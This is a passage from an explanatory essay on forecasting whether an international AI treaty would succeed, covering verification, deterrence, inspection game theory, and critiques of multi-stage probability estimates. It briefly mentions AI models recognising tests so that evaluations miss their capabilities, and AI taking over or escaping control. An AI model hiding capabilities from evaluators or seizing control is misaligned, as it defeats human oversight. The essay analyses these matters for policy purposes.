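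A crisis can also change which treaty governments consider. The expected cut would rise to 20.1% if they considered the strict treaty 80% of the time, but would be 8.4% if they were in a hurry and considered the weak one 80% of the time. Governments asked less of each other after the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl, so the lower figure is more plausible unless someone has prepared a strict text in advance. Even with that text ready, the United States and China would still have to let inspectors in.

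## Why detection and compliance are not separate links

Inspectors could help a treaty succeed by finding cheating in time for someone to stop it, or by making governments too afraid of discovery to cheat. The four-link chain captures neither effect. It multiplies by the probability of detection even when every state complies, so half the time it counts the treaty as a failure because inspectors would have missed a violation if there had been one.

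A treaty can hold because states comply, or because a state cheats and others find the violation and stop it. The chance of success is therefore

adoption × [compliance + (1 − compliance) × detection × response] × effectiveness.

Response is the chance that others stop a detected violation before it does the harm the treaty was written to prevent. If it is 0.60 and the other figures are those of the invented example, the bracket is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.72. The estimate is then 0.20 × 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.072, or 7.2%, compared with 3% for the original product. The links are still independent here, so the whole increase comes from counting detection only when someone cheats.

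With compliance fixed at 0.60, detection adds little to the estimated chance of success, which would rise from 6% if inspectors never caught anyone to 10% if they caught every cheat and others always stopped the cheating.

The new formula also replaces the chain rule's P(D|A,C), the probability of detection given that states comply, with P(D|A, not C), the probability of detecting the violations that governments actually commit. Suppose half of all governments could hide a project well, with a 20% chance of discovery, and the other half would hide it badly, with an 80% chance. The average is still 50%. But if only the governments that hide projects well cheat, the right figure is 20%, and the overall estimate falls to 6.5%.

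### Stopping a violation after inspectors find it

Fred Iklé argued in *After Detection—What?* (1961) that a government holds back from violating a treaty if it fears that the other parties' reaction will outweigh what it gains, and that the risk of discovery alone does not deter it.

Researchers on AI treaties have written much more about finding violations than about stopping them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, study how to find and control AI chips but stop at detection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list possible responses, such as breaking the same rule in return, imposing sanctions, withdrawing security guarantees and attacking the violator's facilities. Most of these responses would hurt both sides, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues hope the threat would be enough to deter violations.

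Two nuclear cases show why response needs its own estimate. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In 1989, six years later, the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. Threats, sanctions and negotiations followed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments learned of both violations years before the violations could do the most harm, but they stopped only the Soviet one.

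A violation of an AI treaty might leave much less time to respond. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that finding a banned training run after someone has trained and copied the model gives "information, not a warning". He recommends monitoring chips during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences that the parties agree on in advance.

The 0.60 for response is also an average over very different violators. The United States and China together could probably shut down a secret project in a small country. If one of them were the violator, the other might have to choose between tolerating the project and risking a war. A forecaster who worries mainly about those two should therefore use a lower figure.

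### How the chance of being caught changes compliance

In the simplest model of deterrence, a state cheats if its gain is greater than the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. Compliance then depends on the chance of detection, so a forecaster can't set the two probabilities separately.

Suppose she doesn't know how much a government would gain by cheating and considers every value from 0 to 50 equally likely. The penalty is 60. If the chance of detection is 0.50, the government complies whenever the gain is below 30, which has a probability of 60%, as in the running example. The table shows how the probability of compliance changes with the chance of detection.

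| Detection | Compliance | Chance of success | Chance of success if compliance stayed at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 9.8% | 7.9% |

Detection now matters a great deal, almost entirely because of the cheating it prevents.

The dependence also lowers the average chance of success when detection is uncertain. Suppose the forecaster thinks detection is equally likely to be 0.20 or 0.80. Detection still averages 0.50 and compliance 0.60, but the chance of success averages 6.6%, less than the 7.2% she gets by using the averages. Most cheating happens where inspectors are bad, so good inspectors have few cheats to catch. Using averages gave too low an answer when a crisis raised several links at once. It gives too high an answer here, even though two links rise together, because inspectors are useful as a backup only when compliance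 fails.

The chance of detection deters a government only as far as the government believes in it. A secret surveillance method may catch cheats but won't discourage them, while publishing every detail helps cheats get around it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting outsiders test some methods publicly and keeping others confidential, so that a government considering a violation has to worry about both.

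Good deterrence can also make it harder to respond to an alarm. Suppose inspectors wrongly raise the alarm about 5% of honest states. With detection at 0.50 and compliance at 0.60, about 87% of alarms are real. With detection at 0.80 and compliance at 0.96, only 40% are real, because so few states cheat. Other governments would then have good reason to hesitate before imposing sanctions, let alone bombing a data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend smaller steps for ambiguous cases, from asking for an explanation to demanding that the state temporarily shut down some of its computers.

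A state that hopes to win the AI race outright may not care about the penalty, since its rivals might be unable to impose one after it had won. It would care about whether they could stop it first. Let s be the chance that others catch and stop the project. If the state gets the prize only when they fail and pays the penalty only when they succeed, it cheats when

(1 − s) × prize > s × penalty.

With detection at 0.50 and response at 0.60, s is 0.30, and a government can expect to gain by cheating whenever the prize is worth more than about 43% of the penalty. Realistic penalties for a great power are unlikely to be large compared with permanent military superiority. But this calculation leaves out the deterrent effect of fearing loss of control, since a government that believed superintelligence would escape its control wouldn't regard building it as a prize.

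Deterrence should work better on companies and individual researchers, because their own governments can prosecute them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminalising this research would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. The figure would not apply to a secret project that a government runs itself.

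### The inspection game

The chance of detection, treated so far as a fixed number, depends in practice on how often someone decides to inspect, and that decision depends on how much cheating they expect. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s. In the simplest version, an inspector chooses whether to inspect and a state chooses whether to cheat, each without knowing the other's choice.

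Suppose an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 2 and always catches and stops a violation. A missed violation lowers that payoff by 20. The state gains 10 by cheating and faces a penalty of 40 if caught. Each cell gives the inspector's payoff and then the state's.

| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −2, 0 | −2, −30 |
| Don't inspect | 0, 0 | −20, +10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the state always complied, the inspector would stop inspecting to save money. The state would then cheat, the inspector would start inspecting again, and the state would go back to complying. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side acts unpredictably, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its two options.

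If the inspector inspects with probability i, the state's expected payoff is 10 − 40i from cheating and 0 from complying. These are equal when i is 0.25. If the state cheats with probability x, the inspector's expected loss is 20x from not inspecting and 2 from inspecting. These are equal when x is 0.10. So the inspector inspects a quarter of the time, and the state cheats a tenth of the time.

If the penalty doubles to 80, the state is indifferent when 10 − 80i = 0, so the inspection rate falls to 12.5%. The cheating rate stays at 10% because it depends only on the inspector's costs, which are unchanged. The heavier penalty briefly makes cheating less attractive, but the inspector then has less reason to pay for inspections and cuts them until cheating is as tempting as before. As a result, undetected cheating rises from 7.5% to 8.75%. Making inspections cheaper works better. If they cost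 1 instead of 2, the cheating rate halves.

The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), with the example of police and speeding drivers. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating an opponent who reacts to you as part of nature, like the weather. A forecaster makes this mistake by assigning 0.50 to detection and 0.60 to compliance and leaving both unchanged when the penalty changes.

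Penalties can still help deter cheating, because the result depends on the inspector being free to inspect less. Michael Maschler showed in *A Price Leadership Method for Solving the Inspector's Non-Constant-Sum Game* (1966) that an inspector does better by announcing a rate of inspection and sticking to it. In the example, if the inspector is bound to inspect 26% of the time, the state can expect to lose by cheating, so it complies. With a penalty of 80, a commitment to 13% is enough. Larger penalties therefore reduce the amount of inspection needed to deter cheating.

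The MIRI draft contains both kinds of inspection. Continuous monitoring of declared data centres is close to a binding commitment. Challenge inspections and intelligence work are discretionary, and governments would be tempted to cut back on them after several quiet years. In the game, the rate of cheating also depends on how harmful the inspector thinks an undetected violation would be. If it expected to lose 2,000 instead of 20 from one, the equilibrium rate of cheating would be 0.1%. By the same logic, a government that came to doubt the risks of superintelligence would inspect less, and its rival would have more reason to cheat.

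### Cheats look for the weakest check

A state that decides to cheat can also choose how. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks:

- confirming that developers did the work they declared;
- confirming that the declared work follows the rules;
- confirming that known data centres do no undeclared work;
- confirming that there are no hidden data centres.

A violator has to defeat only one of these checks, so it will choose the one least likely to catch it. If the chances of detection are 90%, 90%, 80% and 30%, the average is about 73%, but the forecast should use a figure close to 30%. Baker and colleagues note that this rule has limits, because the route with the lowest risk might cost too much, and a state could combine several small violations or misjudge which check is weakest.

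Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden data centres is the weakest check. Inspectors can monitor chips whose location they know, and they can follow new ones from the few factories that make them. Finding chips that are already hidden is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for.

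According to them, satellites can still find most facilities with the power of 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, data centres start to look like ordinary commercial buildings. If a state conceals its facilities, even ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might go unnoticed, though the largest would be difficult to hide. The evidence is thin because the figure for satellites comes from a single public analysis, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

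The problem is largest at the beginning. If inspectors track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow, and they need to find only the chips that states hid before the treaty took effect. A forecaster might therefore use a lower probability of detection in the first years and a higher one later. But better algorithms would let a violator do more with the same hidden chips, which would add to the problem over time.

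### Six layers and a shared weakness

Inspectors don't have to rely on one method. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

Each layer has a way of approaching all four tasks, so in principle it could verify compliance without the others.

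Suppose each of the six layers misses a violation half the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all six miss is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, so together they would catch more than 98% of violations.

Now suppose that some shared weakness defeats all six layers at once 10% of the time, and that each layer still misses half of all violations overall. In the other 90% of cases, each layer must then miss with a probability of 0.40 / 0.90, or about 0.44. The chance that all six miss is

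0.10 + 0.90 × 0.44⁶ = 0.107 (using the unrounded figure for 0.44).

The result is 10.7%, almost seven times the first answer, although each layer on its own is as good as before. Adding six more layers with the same weakness would lower it only to 10.0%. Halving the shared weakness to 5% would lower it to 6.1% without any new layers.

The difference matters most when the prize for cheating is very large. If others always stopped the violations they found, a state facing independent layers would cheat only for a prize worth more than 63 times the penalty. With the shared weakness, a prize of about eight times the penalty would be enough.

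Engineers call this common-cause failure, and nuclear safety analysts began to take it seriously in the 1970s. Multiplying the separate failure rates of a reactor's backup systems gives a reassuringly small probability that they will all fail. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a cable fire while using a candle to check for air leaks. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems, though operators cooled it by other means. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi left only one of the plant's thirteen emergency diesel generators supplying power.

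Karl Fleming introduced a simple correction in 1975, the beta-factor model. Beta is the share of a component's failures that also disable its backups. In the six-layer example, each layer fails 50% of the time and 10 of those 50 percentage points come from the shared weakness, so beta is 0.2. Reactor analysts can estimate beta from decades of maintenance records. Nobody has comparable records for AI verification, so any value is a guess. Unlike accidental failures, these failures would come from an opponent looking for a common weakness.

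The six layers share some weaknesses. Whistleblowers, interviews and much intelligence work depend on enough people knowing about a violation, so a small, loyal team would weaken all of them, as would AI systems that replace human researchers. The technical layers all depend on equipment that both sides can trust, and Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around these layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Sensors and recording devices also can't monitor a building that nobody knows to look at.

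Layers can also support each other. Baker and colleagues argue that a state trying to defeat the technical checks would need more people to help it, any of whom might talk. In that case, a violator that got past one layer would be more likely to be caught by another, and the chance that all six layers miss it could be below 1.6%. This seems plausible for a large project, but it would offer less protection against a small one.

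The number of methods is therefore a poor guide to the strength of verification. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on AI research, but says five are not verification in the usual sense. Seventeen apply to declared organisations or declared chips. Most of those would reveal little about a project run by an undeclared organisation using only undeclared chips, although a few, such as monitoring chip factories, could make such a project harder to equip.

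### How confident the researchers are

Researchers who study AI verification are mostly cautiously optimistic, but few give numerical estimates. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified and think states could eventually become confident in verification. They also say that much of the technology is unbuilt or untested, and that it's unclear how well the layers that rely on people would work.

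*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes uses special hardware in each data centre and a separate facility that both sides trust to run checks without exposing secrets. It sees much weaker prospects for verifying detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

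MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* makes the strongest claim. It argues that several methods together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep secret a training operation spread over many places. This claim depends on how the methods' failures are related, just as the 1.6% depends on how its links are related. Scher, who also works at MIRI, is however uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are the most promising ways to find covert projects.

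Baker and colleagues give 90% confidence in compliance as an example of what a government might accept. This is different from a 90% chance of detecting a violation. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a state is complying, and inspectors then report nothing wrong. Her confidence rises to 90% only if the inspectors had about an 83% chance of catching a violation. If she had started at 90%, she would still be at 90% after an inspection that had no chance of catching one.

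Governments also have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley argues that the numbers of inspections Moscow and Washington proposed in the 1963 test-ban talks were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty, not experts' calculations. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is inadequate. Because closer monitoring also exposes more secrets, demanding near-certainty could lower the chance of adoption. The forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of detection under the verification standard governments would accept, which may be lower than the best engineers could achieve.

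### Whether anyone can verify capability

Sceptics think this discussion concerns the wrong quantity, because inspectors can count chips but the danger comes from what AI systems can do, which nobody can measure reliably. Scher acknowledges that setting an upper limit on an AI system's capabilities "is not currently feasible". A test can show that a model can do something, but a poor result may only mean that the testers prompted it badly or that the model recognised the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that many important properties of models may remain unverifiable even if both sides can be sure they are testing the right model.

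Daley agrees that computing power is only a warning indicator. A large training run is visible because it needs chips, electricity and coordination, but developers can also get new abilities from an existing model by letting it compute for longer as it answers. The 1972 agreement on strategic weapons had a similar gap. Satellites could count missile launchers, so the agreement limited launchers, and the United States and the Soviet Union then fitted several warheads to each missile.

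This is a good argument, but for rules about hardware it bears on effectiveness more than on detection. Inspectors might find every hidden chip and still fail to prevent superintelligence because the limit was too high. A forecaster who accepts the argument could cut effectiveness from 0.50 to 0.25, which lowers the running estimate from 7.2% to 3.6%. If she also halved detection for the same reason, and compliance fell with it as in the deterrence example, she would count the same doubt twice and get 2.0%.

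For rules about research, the sceptics' argument does apply to detection. Forbidden research can look much like permitted research, and it may need little equipment. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models were developed with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want more chips. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in any training run on the computers they monitor, which would make it harder to use secret discoveries at scale.

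Inspectors could also test publicly available models for improvements that the permitted methods can't explain. Such an improvement wouldn't prove that anyone had broken the treaty, but it would give inspectors a reason to investigate. They couldn't test a model that its developers kept secret.

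## The multiple-stage fallacy and forecasts of an AI treaty

The overall estimates in the invented example have stayed at 10% or below through every correction. Someone hopeful about a treaty could blame the method, since multiplying several moderate probabilities always gives a small number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, named this error the multiple-stage fallacy and advised people to stop forecasting this way. His main example is a forecast about Donald Trump.

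### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. The stages ran from the crowded early months of the campaign to the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, or about 2%.

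By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's figures for the other two would have given Trump a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 75%. Yudkowsky thought a low number might have been defensible in August, but he criticized Silver for keeping the later stages at 50% when Trump would have to be a much stronger candidate than Silver had imagined to reach them.

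A simple calculation shows how much the later probabilities might have risen. Suppose Silver had known nothing about Trump's strength, so that every chance of passing a stage from 0 to 100% was equally likely, and that this chance was the same at every stage. Trump's chance of passing the first stage is then 1/2. Each pass is evidence of strength, so the chance rises to 2/3 for the second stage, 3/4 for the third, and so on up to 6/7 for the sixth. The chance of passing all six is the product, 1/7 or 14%, about nine times the result of multiplying six probabilities of 1/2. For a candidate who has already passed four stages, the chance of passing the last two is 5/6 × 6/7 = 71%, close to the markets' estimate.

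Silver had no formal model in 2015. According to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, he had turned subjective odds into percentages because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers too little history to build a model on. In early January 2016 he still gave Trump only a 12 or 13% chance of the nomination. At least four of his stages remained, and a 50% chance at each would have given Trump about 6% overall, so Silver's estimate was already higher than his stages implied.

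Silver later suggested that he should have started at 10 to 12%. Sam Wang, a Princeton scientist who forecasts elections from polls, was unimpressed. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), he remarked that the new figure was high enough to reduce embarrassment and low enough to keep Silver credible. Wang thought Silver's real mistake was to overrule the polls, which had long pointed to Trump, and better multiplication wouldn't have fixed that mistake.

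One forecast is also weak evidence against a method. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky chose this example when Trump was already winning. If Silver had used six stages to reach 2% for a candidate who dropped out before Iowa, the forecast would probably have been forgotten.

### How long chains produce small numbers

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis in full. It contains four main complaints:

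- Forecasters multiply unconditional probabilities where the chain rule needs conditional ones.
- Those who know the rule still condition too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes one's beliefs much less than watching him do it.
- They treat every step as necessary when the outcome could come about in another way.
- They prefer moderate probabilities, so every added step pulls the answer down, and a sceptic with a motive can keep adding steps.

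The preference for moderate numbers matters most in long chains. Twenty-four steps at 0.95 each give 29%. If the outcome has a 90% chance, the 24 steps have to average about 0.996, and few people would assign that high a probability to anything in politics. A four-link treaty chain is less affected. Someone who thinks a treaty has an even chance of success needs an average of 0.84 per link, which doesn't seem overconfident. But if she is unsure about each link and assigns 0.50 to all four, her estimate is 6%.

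Yudkowsky thinks that people who have studied overconfidence are especially vulnerable to the multiple-stage fallacy, because they have learned to distrust themselves when they write 90%. The markets' 75% probability that Trump would win the nomination corresponded to roughly an 80% chance that he would collect enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then be nominated at the convention. Those two numbers would have sounded rash coming from a lone forecaster.

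The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced the same charge over a 2021 report that used six steps to estimate a risk of about 5% that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argued that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, with Carlsmith's estimate in between. Soares, who helps run MIRI and is far more pessimistic about AI than Carlsmith, worried that the method had produced the 5% figure.

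Carlsmith also got about 5% from a three-step version, which suggests that the number of steps wasn't decisive, unless he adjusted the two versions to agree. Soares's own estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed more, at 77% in three steps and 69% in six, even though he was looking out for the fallacy. That eight-point drop is small, but Soares has very confident views, and extra steps distort estimates most when the forecaster is unsure.

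### Kaufman's defence and the chain rule

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman had listed many things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding them. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

Kaufman replied that his estimates were already conditional. For example, he had estimated the chance that his cryonics company would go bankrupt assuming that society had not collapsed. He had thought a simulated copy of him was unlikely to be too expensive to run, because a society able to make the copy would probably have very cheap computers. He had also considered other routes, mainly reviving the body itself, which he put below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He wanted cryonics to work and had decided in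 advance what probability would make him sign up, so he was not a sceptic looking for steps to add.

He conceded part of the criticism. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later corrected this. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprises in a row and revise one's beliefs as much as the real surprises would require.

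Kaufman argues that splitting in general makes people think through what has to happen, which protects them from optimistic planning. His evidence is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will click on it, open an account and pay. He says funnels predict fairly well, and much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can measure each step of a funnel on thousands of customers, while a treaty forecaster has to guess every step.

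Other defenders point out that the chain rule is a theorem. If every conditional probability is right, the product is right, however many there are. The error, when there is one, must be in the numbers or in treating optional steps as necessary. (One online critic tried to show that long chains are unreliable by multiplying six probabilities of his own.)

Carlsmith thinks that some claims do need splitting, such as the prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. He thinks the skill lies in choosing the right divisions. If Trump's success at every stage depends on his talent for campaigning, the forecaster should make that talent a premise and estimate how likely he is to have it. Carlsmith accepts that this leaves out some ways of winning, because a poor campaigner can also win.

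### Guesses that come from one outlook

Some defenders of the chain rule expect long chains to produce estimates that are too low, because forecasters underestimate how much their guesses depend on each other. For example, a belief that great powers can't sustain security agreements lowers several estimates at once. When pessimists suppose that Washington and Beijing have signed a treaty, they change that one fact but keep the outlook that made signing seem unlikely.

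Suppose a trader loses money betting against Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. She had a separate reason each time, but by Thursday she should hesitate to bet against Boeing. She has learned that the people on the other side of her bets know something she doesn't, even though she has learned nothing about Boeing.

The same reasoning applies when two people disagree about a treaty. Suppose a pessimist would give each of the four links a 20% chance, an optimist would give each 80%, and the pessimist thinks there is a 20% chance that the optimist is right. Her probability for any one link is then 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32, and multiplying four of these gives 1.0%. But each link that holds is evidence for the optimist. If the treaty enters into force, the pessimist should consider both views equally likely and raise her probability of compliance to 0.50.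 As each further link holds, she should raise detection to 0.68 and then effectiveness to 0.76. The product is 8.3%, about eight times as high, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that she was wrong about treaties in general.

There is little evidence about how often real forecasters neglect correlations between steps. Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for his steps, and someone later calculated the correlations between them. Reviewers who gave a high figure for one step tended to give high figures for others. For instance, those who thought it would be hard to make AI safe also tended to think that unsafe AI would manage to take over. The person who did the calculation advised readers to put almost no trust in it, partly because the correlations aren't independent of each other. It also compares different people, and some could give higher figures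 than others at every step even if they all conditioned correctly.

### Experiments on combined events

Psychologists have found a strong tendency in the opposite direction. At a forecasting conference in July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some of 115 professional analysts to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the others to estimate the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension.

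*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports that analysts gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations than other analysts gave to the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine. Hopeful accounts of an AI treaty often have the same form. An accident frightens both governments, they sign, and inspectors arrive. Readers may well find this more plausible than the bare statement that the United States and China will sign an AI treaty, though it has to be less probable.

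People make a similar mistake even when they could calculate the odds. Maya Bar-Hillel reported in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973) that most of her participants would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red. The seven draws have a 48% chance. A forecaster who estimates a treaty's chance of success as a whole is therefore likely to overestimate it, and estimating each step separately should lower her estimate.

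Splitting an event into the ways it could happen also changes people's estimates. For *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of 92%. Someone who lists ten ways for a treaty to fail will likewise probably think failure more likely than someone who considers failure as a whole, but that difference alone doesn't show whose estimate is more accurate.

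A list can mislead in the other direction by leaving things out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start (*Fault Trees*, 1978). When they removed several major reasons from the diagram, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" from about 8% to 14%. Covering the missing reasons would have required an estimate of about 47%. The four-link treaty chain similarly had no link for stopping a violation once inspectors had found it.

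Tests of whether splitting an estimate into parts improves accuracy have given mixed results. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people for *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). Breaking a quantity into factors and multiplying them helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise it often made the estimates worse. In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin asked for probability distributions instead of single numbers and found that splitting improved neither accuracy nor calibration.

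Kaufman's point about planning has better support. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004) that people who listed the parts of a task, such as holiday shopping, expected it to take longer and were less over-optimistic. But all these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could check fairly soon. Treaties between great powers are too rare for a similar test, so a forecaster who splits her estimate into stages can't cite experiments to show that doing so is more accurate.

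### ControlAI's estimate for a ban

In 2026 the nonprofit ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on developing superintelligence, estimated its own chance of success. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, put it at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. They explain in a note that the figures come mostly from gut feeling, but that they considered six barriers:

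- ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while it grows extremely fast.
- Its cautious assumptions, such as how many people an advertising dollar reaches, have to hold.
- The approach has to work at a scale of about $50 million a year, and donors have to keep giving if a ban takes longer than a year.
- The issue has to become one of the ten most prominent in the United States and in two or three other major countries.
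- The governments that champion a ban have to act on a sound understanding of the danger, without confused public debate leading them astray.
- The major powers, including the United States and China, have to join and try to enforce the ban worldwide. Failing that, the other members have to be strong enough to deter outsiders.

Multiplying the probabilities of six steps gives 10% if they average 0.68, 30% if they average 0.82, and 3% if they average 0.56. Hardly anyone can tell by introspection whether 0.56 or 0.82 is the better estimate for such steps, yet the choice changes the result tenfold.

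When readers asked about the method, one of the three said he had started by giving each barrier a probability conditional on passing the earlier ones. He became uneasy because he was adding a lot of barriers, and people can make an estimate as low as they like by adding more. So he stopped calculating and went with his intuition, which by then was a little lower than it would have been at the start. He also said that two of the three had guessed independently and had each arrived at roughly 10% and 30%.

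This is a reasonable way to use a list of steps, but nobody else can check the result. Readers complained that the only support for the 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year in the original title was a note about gut feeling. They asked for a record of past forecasts and a reason why the larger budget should give 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. Others replied that stating one's confidence as a number is normal in that community. ControlAI changed the title.

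The agreement between the two guesses adds little evidence, because colleagues who run the same campaign probably share an outlook. They were also asking for money, which gave them a motive to stop adding steps. Yudkowsky warned about sceptics who have the opposite motive.

Miotti and colleagues say they model their work on sales funnels, and they have measurements for the early steps. About half of the British lawmakers they briefed went on to support their campaign. They can't have measurements for the last steps, because no comparable set of issues has gone from public prominence to a ban agreed between rival powers. Their 10% figure also refers mainly to adoption. They assume that governments would try to enforce the ban, but a forecaster would still have to estimate compliance, detection and effectiveness before comparing the figure with the product of the probabilities in a whole treaty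 chain.

### A worldwide ban as one stage out of five

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used stages to argue that AI will probably not destroy humanity. He was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. He named five things that might prevent this and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who wrote a reply, paraphrased them in a form that the blogger accepted:

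| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 0.90 |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe | 70% | 0.30 |
| Researchers find better safety methods, and developers use them | 70% | 0.30 |
| People catch AI being dangerous, shut it down and ban it worldwide until it is safe | 60% | 0.40 |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.80 |

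Multiplying the last column gives 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog called even this risk insane and wants much more work on safety. He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, since he had conditioned on the earlier stages. He added that the conjunction fallacy leads people to err in the opposite direction.

Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes sound, but he thought the blogger had still made all of Yudkowsky's errors. He objected most to the blogger's remark that an "outside view" of each step leaves considerable uncertainty. Suppose someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, simply because 99% feels about right for a distant year. They will conclude that superintelligence has a 63% chance of killing everyone in that time. The example also shows that a long chain can make catastrophe look likely if survival requires every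 step, or unlikely if catastrophe does.

He also listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. People could misuse an obedient AI (the blogger separately put this at about 8%), one hostile system could do great damage among many safe ones, or people could gradually lose control through economic competition.

The two 70% figures are a good place to check whether each estimate accounts for the failure of earlier steps. If ordinary training failed to make AI safe, the problem would be harder than Bentham's Bulldog expects, which is a reason to be less hopeful about other methods too. Lowering the second 70% to 40% would double the risk to 5.2%. He could answer that researchers would by then have better tools and AI systems to help them, and the numbers alone can't settle that disagreement.

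His 60% for a ban depends on four steps. AI has to misbehave visibly before it becomes too powerful to stop, people have to understand what they have seen, governments have to agree on a worldwide ban, and the ban has to last until researchers solve the problem. For the four probabilities to multiply to 60%, they would have to average 0.88. In the invented crisis table, governments adopted a treaty in 60% of crises, but all four steps held in only 23.5%. If Bentham's Bulldog used 23.5% instead of 60%, his 2.6% would become 5.0%. The 23.5% is also invented, so it can't correct his estimate, but it shows that a treaty can be much more likely to be adopted than to work.

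Harms also objected that a worldwide ban is MIRI's greatest hope, so it makes little sense to cite the chance of a ban as a reason to think the danger is small. The 2.6% already accounts for the possibility of a ban. Without the ban stage, the blogger's figures give 6.5%, which is closer to what a government should weigh against the drawbacks of a treaty. That is still somewhat too low, because the 10% in his first row also includes the possibility of a ban.

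### Splitting only one side

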